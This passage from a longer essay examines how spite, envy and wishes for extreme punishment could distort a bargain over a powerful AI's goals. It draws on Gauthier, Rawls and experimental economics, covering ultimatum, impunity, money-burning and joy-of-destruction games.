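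Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable. If someone seizes the products of his labour and then offers him a deal, he writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement*, a 2009 blog post about the book). This argument is weaker for a simulated bargain, since a powerful AI could carry out the terms even if no one complied willingly. A designer who adopted the proviso would need a different reason, such as the unfairness of letting people profit from what they had seized.

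The proviso also doesn't stop spite from affecting the division. With a spite weight of 0.5, Ben still gets 67 units without his threat, only about 3 fewer than with it. Gauthier avoids this problem by assuming that bargainers are "non-tuist", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests, as Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*. If this were true of Ben, he would get 50 units.

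The proviso also needs this assumption because it lets people worsen someone else's position when they have no other way to avoid worsening their own. A spiteful Ben could argue that Cora's success makes him worse off, and that wrecking her telescopes is therefore self-defence. To reject this argument, the AI would need a measure of Ben's position that leaves out his feelings about Cora. It would also have to estimate how each person would have fared without the others, which is hard to make sense of for people who grew up in the same society.

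### Threat advantage

The philosopher John Rawls objected to letting threats affect the terms at all. He was criticizing Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, an early attempt to settle a moral dispute with game theory. In Braithwaite's example, Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and they can hear each other through the wall between their homes. If both play at once, Luke suffers more, since he would prefer silence to the din and Matthew would not. Matthew is therefore in a stronger position if they don't agree, and Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to play for every 17 of Luke's.

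Rawls replied in *Justice as Fairness* (1958) that a threat advantage is not a basis for fairness. Matthew wishes Luke no harm and gets the extra evenings only because a breakdown would bother him less. If he also enjoyed spoiling Luke's music, a breakdown would bother him even less and he could demand more. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls extends the objection to bargaining advantages that build up through a society's history. The extended objection would count against using the world without the AI as a baseline, since some people owe their comfortable position in that world to past injustice.

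In Rawls's own procedure, people commit to general principles before they know how those principles will affect them. He compares this to designing a practice in which a person's "enemy were to assign him his place". Someone who might turn out to be a heretic would be unlikely to choose a rule that gave fanatics power over heretics.

Rawls, like Gauthier, makes the task easier by assuming that the parties are rational and largely free of envy, except where they think an inequality is unjust. Sincere fanatics might still be a problem, because someone who believed that all heretics deserved punishment, including himself if he became one, could propose that principle even without knowing his position in society. The others would refuse, but the procedure would then need a way to continue without his consent. In a simulated version, the delegates could not know whom they represented, so they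 could no longer bargain for what particular people want.

| Rule | Who gains from wanting harm | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each party | Spoilants, who may get everything; ordinary spite gains nothing | The result can depend on tiny differences in what spoilants want |
| World without the AI | Spiteful people, especially if their victims are already suffering | Existing injustices affect the terms |
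| Pareto improvements only | People whose hatred has a very high price | A single objector can block everything |
| Equal shares, used freely | Spoilants, as much as under the lottery | Owners can use their shares to hurt others |
| Majority vote | Members of a united majority | Minorities have no protection |
| Sum with equal variances | Anyone who wants exactly one outcome, harmful or not | People with the most to fear lose influence |
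| Gauthier's proviso | Spiteful people, unless the AI ignores their spite | The AI must estimate how people would fare without one another |
| Rawls's procedure | Probably nobody, if the others can overrule fanatics | Delegates cannot bargain for particular people's wishes |

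## Rejected offers in ultimatum experiments

The damage spite and envy would do in a bargain depends on how strong they are in real people. Economists have most often looked for them with the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject a proposer's single offer and leave both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would make the smallest one possible.

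*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment in Germany, with sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% and the most common was half, which 7 of the 21 proposers chose. One responder gave up 1.20 marks rather than let the proposer keep 2.80. When the participants came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders turned down 5 of the 21 offers.

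Later experiments gave similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is fairly low because most offers are generous. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

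These rejections don't look like beginners' mistakes. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pools data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones.

Of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, 28 came from the United States, and nearly two thirds came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students, so the participants do not represent people in general. Average offers ranged from 26% in an experiment in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in one in Japan, though offers did not differ significantly between world regions. However, responders in Asia rejected offers more often than those in the United States.

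Much more data now comes from economics classes, where teachers have run the game on a shared online platform, mostly without paying the students. Among about 10,500 of these offers, half was again the most common. Acceptance rose fairly steadily with the size of the offer, then jumped at exactly 50%, by about 16 percentage points in games played once. Students also took 7 seconds on average to respond to an offer of half, but nearly 11 seconds for 49%. Envy alone would not produce such a jump, because a gap of two points out of 100 should bother an envious person only slightly, so students seem to treat an equal split as special.

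### What a rejection could mean

Suppose Cora offers Ben 20 units out of 100 and he refuses. If he is envious, he has given up 20 units to close a gap of 60, which is worthwhile if his envy weight is above 1/3. If he is spiteful, he has given up 20 units to destroy 80 of hers, which is worthwhile if his spite weight is above 1/4. He might instead be angry that she chose to treat him unfairly, or want a reputation for refusing low offers.

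These motives would affect a bargain over an AI differently. Suppose Ben refuses anything below 24%. If he refuses out of envy, the Nash solution still gives him half, as long as a unit of resources is worth the same to both parties. If he refuses out of spite, it gives him 62%. He has no reason to refuse a fair offer if he is only punishing unfair ones, or to refuse in secret if he is only protecting his reputation.

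The ordinary game can't tell these motives apart, but changing its rules can help:

| Motive | Low offer chosen at random, with the rest going to another person | Low offer when the proposer keeps their share regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Reject | Accept |
| Spite | Reject | Accept |
| Wish to punish unfair treatment | Accept | Accept |
| Anger or pride, whatever the consequences | Accept | Reject |
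| Reputation | Accept, unless others would see it as weakness | Reject only if others would find out |

In most ultimatum experiments, players have little reason to build a reputation for toughness, since they are anonymous and don't expect to meet again. They may still reject low offers out of habit, because in everyday life giving way once can invite further demands.

### Offers that nobody chose

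*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people reject far fewer low offers when they believe they are playing against a computer. This alone doesn't rule out envy or spite, because a computer has no earnings to envy or destroy. A better test is one where the offer is chosen at random but another person still stands to receive the rest of the money.

In a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept out of $10. The average was about $2.90 when the other player had chosen the division, about $2.10 when a third person with nothing to gain had chosen it, and about $1.20 when it was drawn at random. Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits the first average with an envy weight of about 0.7 and the last with a weight of about 0.16. But for any given offer, the gap between the two players' earnings was the same in all three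 cases, so most of what looks like envy in the ordinary game seems to be a reaction to how the other player behaved.

In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher compared ultimatum games in which the proposer could always offer 2 points out of 10 and keep 8, but the only alternative differed from game to game.

| The proposer's only alternative | Responders who rejected the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|
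| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None (both options were 8–2) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

If responders cared only about the final division, all four rejection rates would be the same. When the proposer had no choice, responders rejected the offer less than half as often as in the first game. The 18% who still refused may have been envious or spiteful, since they had no unfair decision to punish. Half as many refused when the proposer's alternative was even worse for them, which suggests that a comparatively kind choice can partly make up for an unequal result.

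A simulated bargain resembles the random draw in that no other participant chooses to make Ben a mean offer. But people would still have designed the rules that set its terms, and if Ben thought they had cheated him, he might react as he would to an unfair proposer.

### When the proposer loses nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. Neither envy nor spite gives the responder a reason to refuse. By refusing, an envious responder would widen the gap between their payoffs, and a spiteful one would lose money without hurting the proposer.

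Experiments on the impunity game have produced conflicting results. In 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found that responders hardly ever refused offers. They also found that hiding responders' choices from the experimenters in the ultimatum game had much less effect than removing responders' power to punish. In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. A similar share refused even when the proposer would never find out. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* interprets these refusals as a wish not to take part in an unfair interaction.

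*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) points out weaknesses in both experiments. Bolton and Zwick's proposers knew which game they were playing and made more unfair offers when responders could not punish them, so responders may have come to expect such offers. Yamagishi's team controlled which offers people saw, so some participants may have doubted that a real proposer was affected.

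To avoid both problems, Buskens and colleagues had proposers choose between an equal split and keeping 80%. Only the responders knew which game they were playing. Each person played 48 games with changing, anonymous partners, and proposers learned nothing about the outcomes until they saw their total points at the end. Responders therefore couldn't use rejections to send a message or build a reputation. They rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

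*Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reports that participants refused offers of 15, 10 and 5 out of 50 more often when refusing would take away the proposer's money as well as their own.

Anger doesn't explain the pattern well. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, responders said that unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game, where they nearly always accepted, than in the ultimatum game. Frowning, measured with electrodes on the face, did not predict rejection either. Participants rated their anger afterwards and reported little overall, so stronger provocation might produce different results. But about four fifths of the rejections seem to have depended on the proposer losing money, whether the responder wanted to close the gap, harm the proposer or punish unfairness.

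### Fair and unfair punishers

One way to tell whether people reject low offers out of fairness or from less principled motives is to see how they divide money when the other player has no say. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had the same people play both the ultimatum game and this second game, called the dictator game. Someone who believes in fair shares should give half as a dictator and reject low offers as a responder. A selfish person should give nothing but accept any positive offer. Someone who gives nothing and also rejects low offers fits neither description.

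The first study covered 754 adults, a representative sample of a Spanish city, and the second covered 623 first-year university students. The sum to be split was €20, and responders stated in advance which offers they would accept. In the city sample 45% refused every offer below an equal split, compared with 19% of the students. Of the people who refused, 70% in the city and 72% at the university gave half in the dictator game, while 17% and 15%, respectively, gave nothing.

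The people who kept everything for themselves but refused to accept less than half from others made up about 8% of the city sample and 3% of the students. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call them spiteful, but describe the motive as a concern for relative standing, which would make many of them envious in the sense used here. An envious person who feels no guilt about being ahead would make the same choices as a spiteful one. Some may also have been hypocrites who resented unfairness only when they were treated unfairly themselves.

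Many of these refusals cost little because only one participant in ten received real payment, so refusing €8 meant giving up 80 cents on average. Asking people to decide in advance also seems to encourage refusal. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that asked for advance decisions, after allowing for other differences.

A different test gives a much larger proportion of spiteful people. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 of 453 participants, playing for Japanese yen, rejected at least one unfair offer. Of these, 144 also paid to punish someone who had treated a stranger unfairly, and this group was more generous than average in other games. The researchers classed the remaining 119, or 45% of those who rejected, as spiteful punishers. This label is too broad, because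 a person may refuse to accept unfair treatment but see no reason to spend money defending a stranger, and that doesn't show any wish to harm people who have done nothing wrong.

### How strong is envy?

Fehr and Schmidt chose the envy weights in their model to match earlier ultimatum experiments. They gave 30% of people a weight of 0, 30% a weight of 0.5, 30% a weight of 1 and 10% a weight of 4. The first group would accept any offer, and the others would reject offers below 25%, 33% and 44% respectively. The weights imply that 70% of people would reject an offer of 20%, about twice the rate that Buskens and colleagues later found.

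Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 145 estimates of the envy weight from experiments in economics, psychology and neuroscience. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they put the average at 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.30 and 0.64. At 0.467, a person's minimum acceptable share is

0.467/(1 + 2 × 0.467) = 24%

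The table compares this with other estimates, including one that Blanco, Engelmann and Normann obtained in 2011 by measuring each participant's envy separately.

| Estimate | Envy weight | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, average of the four groups | 0.85 | 31% |
| Blanco and colleagues, average | 1.18 | 35% |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, main estimate | 0.467 | 24% |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.34 | 20% |
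| Simple average of estimates from games | 0.63 | 28% |
| Simple average of estimates from individual choices | 0.12 | 10% |

The minimums in the table are for a person with the average weight. The average minimum across a population can be lower, and in Fehr and Schmidt's four groups it is 22%.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative for a simulated bargain. In games such as the ultimatum game, participants respond to what another person has done, while in the individual choices they only pick between divisions of money for themselves and someone else. The average envy weight is about five times as high in games as in individual choices, where more than half of the estimates are below zero, meaning that people would give up a little to help someone who was already ahead of them. As Nunnari and Pozzi suggest, the estimates from games probably include a wish to answer unfair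 behaviour as well as a dislike of unequal results. Blount's experiment is consistent with this, since the implied weight fell similarly when chance replaced the proposer.

The meta-analysis also contains indirect evidence that typical participants are not spiteful toward people who are already behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's full model, such spite would show up as a negative guilt weight. The average guilt weight was 0.33, and only 20 of 144 estimates were negative, which suggests that typical participants disliked being too far ahead of others.

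However, most of these figures are group averages, which can hide an envious minority. In one study in the collection, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk sorted participants into three types. About 88% belonged to the two types with slightly negative envy weights, and the other 12% had a weight of 0.44. The average was close to zero, but a bargain that needs everyone's consent also has to satisfy the 12% who were clearly envious.

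### When much more is at stake

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the minimum acceptable share doesn't depend on the amount of money, so someone who refuses $2 out of $10 should also refuse $2 million out of $10 million. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates in experiments fell gradually as the sum grew. Increasing the sum by 48% reduced rejections by about as much as offering the responder one more percentage point of it. Half of the experiments used $10 or less, and in the largest, people divided a sum equal to about 18% of average annual income in their country.

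In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested much higher stakes in poor villages in northeast India. They varied the sum to be split from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest being worth about 1,600 hours of work. Their instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers so that the researchers could see how responders reacted. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer.

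This suggests that many people will give up only a limited amount to punish a stranger or avoid being outdone. If Ben would give up at most 5 units to stop Cora doing better than him, he might refuse a quarter of 20 units but would accept 1% of 1,000. In a bargain over a large part of the universe, his minimum acceptable share would be negligible. Fixed weights like those in the earlier formulas would then greatly exaggerate the effects of spite and envy.

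There are several reasons not to rely on this. With only 24 responders, the true refusal rate could be as high as about a fifth, and even a tiny rate would mean millions of people refusing worldwide. The villagers also had pressing uses for the money, so refusing it was a real sacrifice. Someone with a share of a galaxy might satisfy every personal need with a small part of it, and could then give up the rest to make a rival worse off without sacrificing much.

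Failed talks would also have to leave Ben with as little as rejecting an offer would have left the villagers. If he could return to a comfortable life without the AI, refusing would be easier. The responders in these experiments also did not hate the proposers. Someone who would accept a small share from an anonymous neighbour might refuse it from a member of a group he wanted to see destroyed.

### How spite can keep offers fair

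Refusing a low offer can help other people. Suppose a selfish proposer can offer either 50 units out of 100, which everyone would accept, or 20. The low offer earns the proposer 80 units if the responder accepts, so it is more profitable on average as long as the chance of refusal is below 37.5%. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, a third of responders refused, which was almost enough to make the equal split more profitable. If fewer had refused, unfair offers would have been even more profitable, whatever the responders' reasons for refusing.

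In 2014, the philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead used an evolutionary model to show that spite can help fairness evolve. In their version of the ultimatum game, players make either fair or unfair offers, accept or reject unfair ones, and pass on their strategies in proportion to their success. A spiteful player makes unfair offers but rejects them from others. This strategy normally does badly, because a player who rejects an offer gives up a share and gets nothing in return.

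Forber and Smead changed the model so that players met others with different strategies more often than chance would allow. Spite could then spread because it mainly harmed competing strategies, and a strategy can spread by losing less than its rivals. The same change made fair offers more likely to evolve, because spiteful responders accepted half but might refuse anything less, leaving the proposer with nothing.

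The model shows that this can happen, but not that human fairness began this way. That is still a reason not to treat every rejection as a defect, even when the motive is ugly. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn that punishment by people who break the rules themselves can start conflicts and undermine cooperation, so the benefit is not guaranteed.

Spite helps keep a division fair only when someone is tempted to make an unfair offer. A simulated bargain that used the Nash solution would not need it, because equally placed selfish people would get equal shares without any threat of refusal. But if people bargained in person over whether to build the AI and on what terms, those who expected the others to accept almost anything would have less reason to offer them a fair share.

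## How many people pay to harm others

Someone who rejects a low offer may be responding to unfair treatment. Economists have also run experiments in which people can pay to harm someone who has been generous, or a stranger who has done nothing to them. These are better tests for spite, though participants can also do harm out of fear, envy or even boredom.

### Punishing generous people

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each round, every member got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor ended up 0.6 worse off. Members finished a round with 20 tokens each if nobody contributed and 32 each if everyone contributed everything.

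In one version, members saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Each token they spent took three from the person they punished. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, but nobody learned who had punished them.

Members often punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Boston, they spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each person who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Some may have acted out of envy, because a low contributor keeps more tokens and gets just as much from the project. But punishment also supported cooperation. Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, and without it they dwindled almost everywhere.

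Some members also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, but in others students punished high contributors as much as low ones. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
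|---|---|---|
| Boston (least antisocial punishment) | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat (most antisocial punishment) | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In the last three cities, the power to punish did not increase cooperation. Low contributors had little reason to give more if others might punish them for that too.

Envy does not explain antisocial punishment well. If Cora contributes more than Ben, she has fewer tokens than he does before anyone is punished, so he has nothing to envy. If he is spiteful, he will punish her as long as he gives her losses more than 1/3 the weight of his own, because each token he spends removes three of hers.

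Revenge is a more likely motive in most of the cities. Students punished in one round generally did more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, such as resentment of do-gooders, a wish to come out ahead of others, and a hope that high contributors would give even more.

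Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Students in one city can't represent a whole country, and the correlation doesn't establish causation. But if weak courts lead people to take revenge, a bargain based on what people want today would include some hostile wishes they might not have had under better institutions.

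### Burning other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) gave people a single chance to destroy one another's money, so grievances could not build up over repeated rounds as they can in a ten-round public-goods game. The 116 participants, mostly students, played at separate computers in groups of four and never learned who the others were. They first won money by betting. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet had more to bet with and then received a large gift. Afterwards, these favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

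Players could then pay to "burn" each other's money, which earned them nothing. Even so, 62.5% of participants did it, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings.

The price of burning a pound was 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. About as many people burned money at 25 pence as at the lower prices, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to deter nearly everyone. The average amount burned was lower at 25 pence, about £3.15 per player compared with £5.64 at the other prices. Players facing the highest price still spent about 15% of their own earnings on burning.

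Under the simple formula for spite, Ben burns Cora's money whenever his spite weight is above the price. If people's weights were spread between 0.02 and 0.25, far fewer would have burned money at 25 pence than at 2 pence. No such fall appeared, so either nearly all the burners had weights above 0.25, or a fixed weight describes their motives poorly. A modest fall could also have gone unnoticed with so few people at each price.

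Much of the burning seems to have been a response to the gifts. Players who had received no gift burned far more of others' gift money than of others' betting winnings. Almost nine in ten of these burners took at least as much from each player with a gift as from the other player without one. This looks like envy or anger about an unfair procedure. Players with gifts burned money too, perhaps because they expected the others to burn theirs. About 15% of these burners took at least as much from the poorer players as from other players with gifts, which neither envy nor a dislike of inequality would explain.

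*Fear the evil eye* reports a later version of the experiment that made self-defence pointless. Everyone decided how much to burn, but only one player's decision, picked at random, took effect. Almost half of the players still chose to burn money, and their choices would have destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. About three quarters of the players chose to burn richer people's money at least as heavily as poorer people's. Money-burning experiments therefore show that many people will pay to reduce the earnings of someone who is ahead, but they are weaker evidence of how many would harm someone who is not.

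### Destruction without a grievance

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) introduced the joy-of-destruction game in *The pleasure of being nasty*. Two anonymous players each receive some money and decide how much of the other's to destroy. Neither has wronged the other or received an unfair gift, and they receive equal amounts on average. In the original game, destroying money was free, and players made this choice repeatedly.

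In one version, the computer also destroyed some money at random, so victims could not tell whether the other player was to blame. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions in this version, compared with 8.5% when victims could tell, according to Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments. Players who had received less money did not destroy more, so envy does not seem to have been the reason.

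In 2011, Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann ran a version of the game that people played only once, in which a player could pay one unit of money to destroy five of another player's. A quarter of the players still did so when they could hide it.

Even in this game, a player may attack because they expect the other to do the same. Both players decide at the same time, so an attack does not protect anyone, but people may want to get even for harm they expect. More than half of those who secretly destroyed money in the 2011 experiment expected the other player to destroy theirs. Those who destroyed money without expecting this made up about 11% of all participants.

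Fear has a much larger effect when striking first does offer protection. In a 2014 experiment by Abbink and Thomas de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. Most players used this power when both had it, but nobody did when only one had it. The table compares the results of these games with those of an online experiment that Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2026, in which only one player could do harm.

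| Game | How often players did harm |
|---|---|
| Both can destroy for free, repeatedly and in secret | Almost 40% of decisions |
| The same, but victims can tell | 8.5% of decisions |
| Both can destroy once in secret, paying 1 to destroy 5 | 26% of players |
| The same, but victims can tell | 10% of players |
| Either can pay to disable the other | 78% |
| Only one can pay to disable the other | 0% |
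| Only one can destroy, for free, in an online game | About 11% of players |

In two other one-sided experiments that Jeon and Mago describe, 4% and 15.5% of players harmed another player. The share of people who will harm an anonymous stranger when they have nothing to fear therefore plausibly ranges from almost none to about one in six. This is lower than in games where both sides can attack in secret or disable each other.

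The difference matters for the bargain over a shared AI. People who attack out of fear would stop without asking for compensation if the procedure guaranteed that nobody could attack them, but people who enjoy the harm would ask to be compensated for giving it up.

### The same people, again and again

If players harm others in 30% of their decisions, 30% of people could be doing it every time, or everyone could be doing it 30% of the time. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, studied this by giving each participant many chances to harm others in auctions.

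Groups of three students bid for an imaginary item. They made first bids, learned the highest one, and then made final bids. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid, and the losers could buy an identical item elsewhere at a fixed price. Suppose Cora has bid 100, and Ben has bid 40 and decided to buy elsewhere. If Ben raises his bid to 99, Cora has to pay at least 99. Raising his bid costs Ben nothing and can't make him win by accident, and Cora can't tell whether he did it out of spite or because he wanted the item.

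Each of the 48 students took part in 16 auctions, and 45 of them had at least one opportunity to harm the winner. Five did as much harm as possible every time, and six never did any. Thirteen did the maximum at least half the time, and 14 did none at least half the time. Nearly 70% of all decisions were to do either the maximum harm or none, and the amount of money the winner stood to lose did not affect these decisions.

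Most students behaved consistently, which suggests that people differ in a fairly stable way. But the experiment does not measure how spiteful the harmful bidders were. The formula predicts their all-or-nothing pattern whenever harm is free, because someone with a spite weight of 0.001 then has as much reason to do the maximum as someone with a weight of 2. Many of the harmful bidders might have stopped if each euro of harm had cost them 10 cents.

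Raising a bid is also normal in an auction, so some students may have thought they were competing, not hurting anyone. Kimbrough and Reiss found that these bids did not simply match the item's value to the bidder or the fixed price. Harmful bids were about as frequent in later auctions as in earlier ones, but more of them did the maximum harm. Average harm rose mainly because ten students did more harm over time. They may have discovered that they liked harming others, or they may have only gradually noticed how far they could safely raise a bid.

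### Estimates for whole populations

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) is the largest collection of results, combining 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. It defines harm as reducing another player's income without any chance of gaining money from it, and it leaves out ultimatum games. On average, participants did harm in 29% of their decisions and destroyed 20% of what they could have destroyed.

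The average combines games with very different rates of harm. In vendetta games, where players take turns stealing from each other at a loss, they did harm in 60% of decisions. The rate was 34% in joy-of-destruction games, 23% in money-burning games, and 14% in cooperation games that let players answer punishment with more punishment. Karakostas and colleagues think the rates for each game are more informative than the overall average.

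Charging participants to harm others reduced harm only modestly. They did harm in 34% of decisions when it was free and 28% when they had to pay. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, the reduction was about six percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The studies set prices too differently for the analysis to show how quickly harm falls as the price rises.

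A 2024 study by Bauer and colleagues found much lower rates in joy-of-destruction tasks with more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults. According to Jeon and Mago, about 4% chose to destroy when deciding alone and about 13% when deciding as part of a group. People seem to have felt less responsible when nobody could trace the result to them. Destruction fell again when others could see their choices or the group had to discuss its reasons.

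Given the size and range of the samples, the share of adults who will harm a stranger for no reason is probably closer to 4% than to the original experiment's 40%. But the group figure may be more relevant to a moral parliament, where each person would be responsible for one vote among billions and delegates would do the voting.

Envy and related preferences seem to be more widespread. *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) sorted a broad sample of the Swiss population by how they divided money between themselves and others. It found three main types: people who were mostly selfish, altruistic, or averse to inequality. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) found the same three types in a representative sample, but only the first two among students.

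Most laboratory experiments use students, so they may underestimate how many people dislike inequality. This would fit the Spanish ultimatum experiment described earlier, in which city residents were more than twice as likely as students to refuse any offer below half. But disliking inequality can include discomfort at having more than others, so it is not the same as envy.

None of the three types is spiteful, which suggests that people who want others to have less whatever the circumstances are not a large share of the population. They could still be a small share, because a method that looks for the few types that best describe everyone may group 2% or 3% of people with a larger type they partly resemble. Fehr and Charness (2025) review the wider literature in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people care about others' outcomes in some way and that purely selfish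 people are a minority.

### Who the victims are

Most of these experiments hide who the victim is, so they don't measure hatred of particular groups. In the 2026 online experiment, with more than 400 Americans, players were more destructive when they were told which political party the other person supported. The effect was strong among Democrats whatever the other person's income, but it appeared among Republicans only when they didn't know that person's income.

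Jeon and Mago also describe an experiment with adolescents in eastern Slovakia in which some victims belonged to the Roma minority. Participants who had seen their peers act destructively were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. In Indonesia, people who had lived through the civil war in Aceh were more destructive, especially toward members of another ethnic group. Dividing strangers into arbitrary groups did not have this effect, so the hostility seems to depend on a history between the groups.

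Across money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, Karakostas and colleagues found that players destroyed about five percentage points more of an outsider's money than of a fellow group member's. They found no clear difference when they included all types of game. Few of the studies used groups with a serious history of conflict, so the average is probably weak evidence of how people treat those they hate.

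A small spiteful minority can greatly reduce one person's share if all its members target that person. Suppose 11 out of 100 people would each give up one unit to destroy five of Cora's, which implies a spite weight of at least 0.2. If they dislike nobody else and their weight is exactly 0.2, compensating them for each unit Cora receives takes 2.2 units in total. The Nash solution then gives her about 0.31 units instead of one.

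### Would they do it outside the laboratory?

A participant with nothing to do except press a button marked "destroy" may press it out of boredom, or because the experimenter seems to expect it. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, players destroyed much less when they had something else to do. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* points out that few earlier experiments let people choose between harming and helping, and that harm might be rarer if people had that choice.

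A study of 480 people in rural Namibia tested whether the experimenter's presence mattered. When participants had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, 15.8% destroyed money. When the experimenter could identify their choices but they did not have to report them, 29.8% did. When nobody could identify their choices, 19.4% did. If participants had mainly been trying to please the experimenter, they should have destroyed money most often when they had to report in person, but they did so least often then.

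Other evidence suggests that the results are not just a product of the laboratory. Karakostas and colleagues found more harm in field experiments than in laboratory ones. They also found no sign that researchers had mainly published the most shocking results; if anything, there was less destruction in published studies than in unpublished ones.

Conditions in the field may help explain the difference. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed a stranger's money, compared with 23% of those from better areas. Someone who has always competed for scarce grass may see a stranger as a rival. A powerful AI could end that kind of scarcity, which might remove some of the hostility, but people would bargain over the AI's objectives with the attitudes they already have.

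Small stakes are a more serious limitation. Participants usually give up pennies to destroy a few pounds of someone else's money, so the victim loses little. One comparison found that people destroyed only slightly less when the money was real than when it was imaginary, but this doesn't show what they would do if the harm were severe. Some might be horrified at the thought of seriously hurting someone, while others might hate someone enough to want to do more harm than these experiments allow.

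It is also unclear whether this behaviour is spite. Critics of these experiments often suspect that it is a dislike of inequality, and in money-burning games much of it probably is. But Karakostas and colleagues compared studies and found that players put at an unfair disadvantage did no more harm than players in equal positions. They had trouble explaining this, and suggest that disadvantaged players may have held back because they expected less harm from richer ones. Using an unfair procedure to distribute the money did increase the frequency of harm by about nine percentage points, which suggests anger about how people were treated more than envy of what others had.

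### Wishes for extreme punishment

Yudkowsky's spoilants want something far worse than a stranger losing a few pounds. The closest thing in ordinary life may be the belief that sinners should suffer forever, which Macé and colleagues observe has been part of various belief systems. They suggest that it may come from a desire for revenge that extends far beyond its original purpose of deterrence.

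Counting everyone who believes in hell as a spoilant would greatly overestimate the danger. A believer may hope that hell is empty, or may think it is just but leave the punishment to God and be appalled if an AI inflicted it. Only someone who wanted the AI to inflict the punishment would demand it in a bargain, or demand something in return for giving it up.

A more useful survey would ask people what they would choose if it were up to them, whom they would punish, and what they would accept instead. The last question matters because spoilants who would accept harmless resources do far less damage than those who would settle only for a milder punishment. It would also help to know how many of these wishes to punish depend on beliefs that people might change on reflection.

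Even a good survey might not rule out a dangerous minority. If researchers asked 10,000 randomly chosen people and found no spoilants, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about 2.4 million people worldwide. If they found ten, some might have misread the question or answered as a joke.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the bargaining rule. If three in 10,000 people were spoilants who would accept harmless resources, then in the earlier model with a lottery they would get everything only if Hell were about 11 million times as bad as Heaven is good. If bargaining started from each party's worst outcome, Hell would need to be only about 3,300 times as bad. A designer who chose the second rule would need to know much more about rare, extreme wishes than anyone could learn from experiments with small sums of money.

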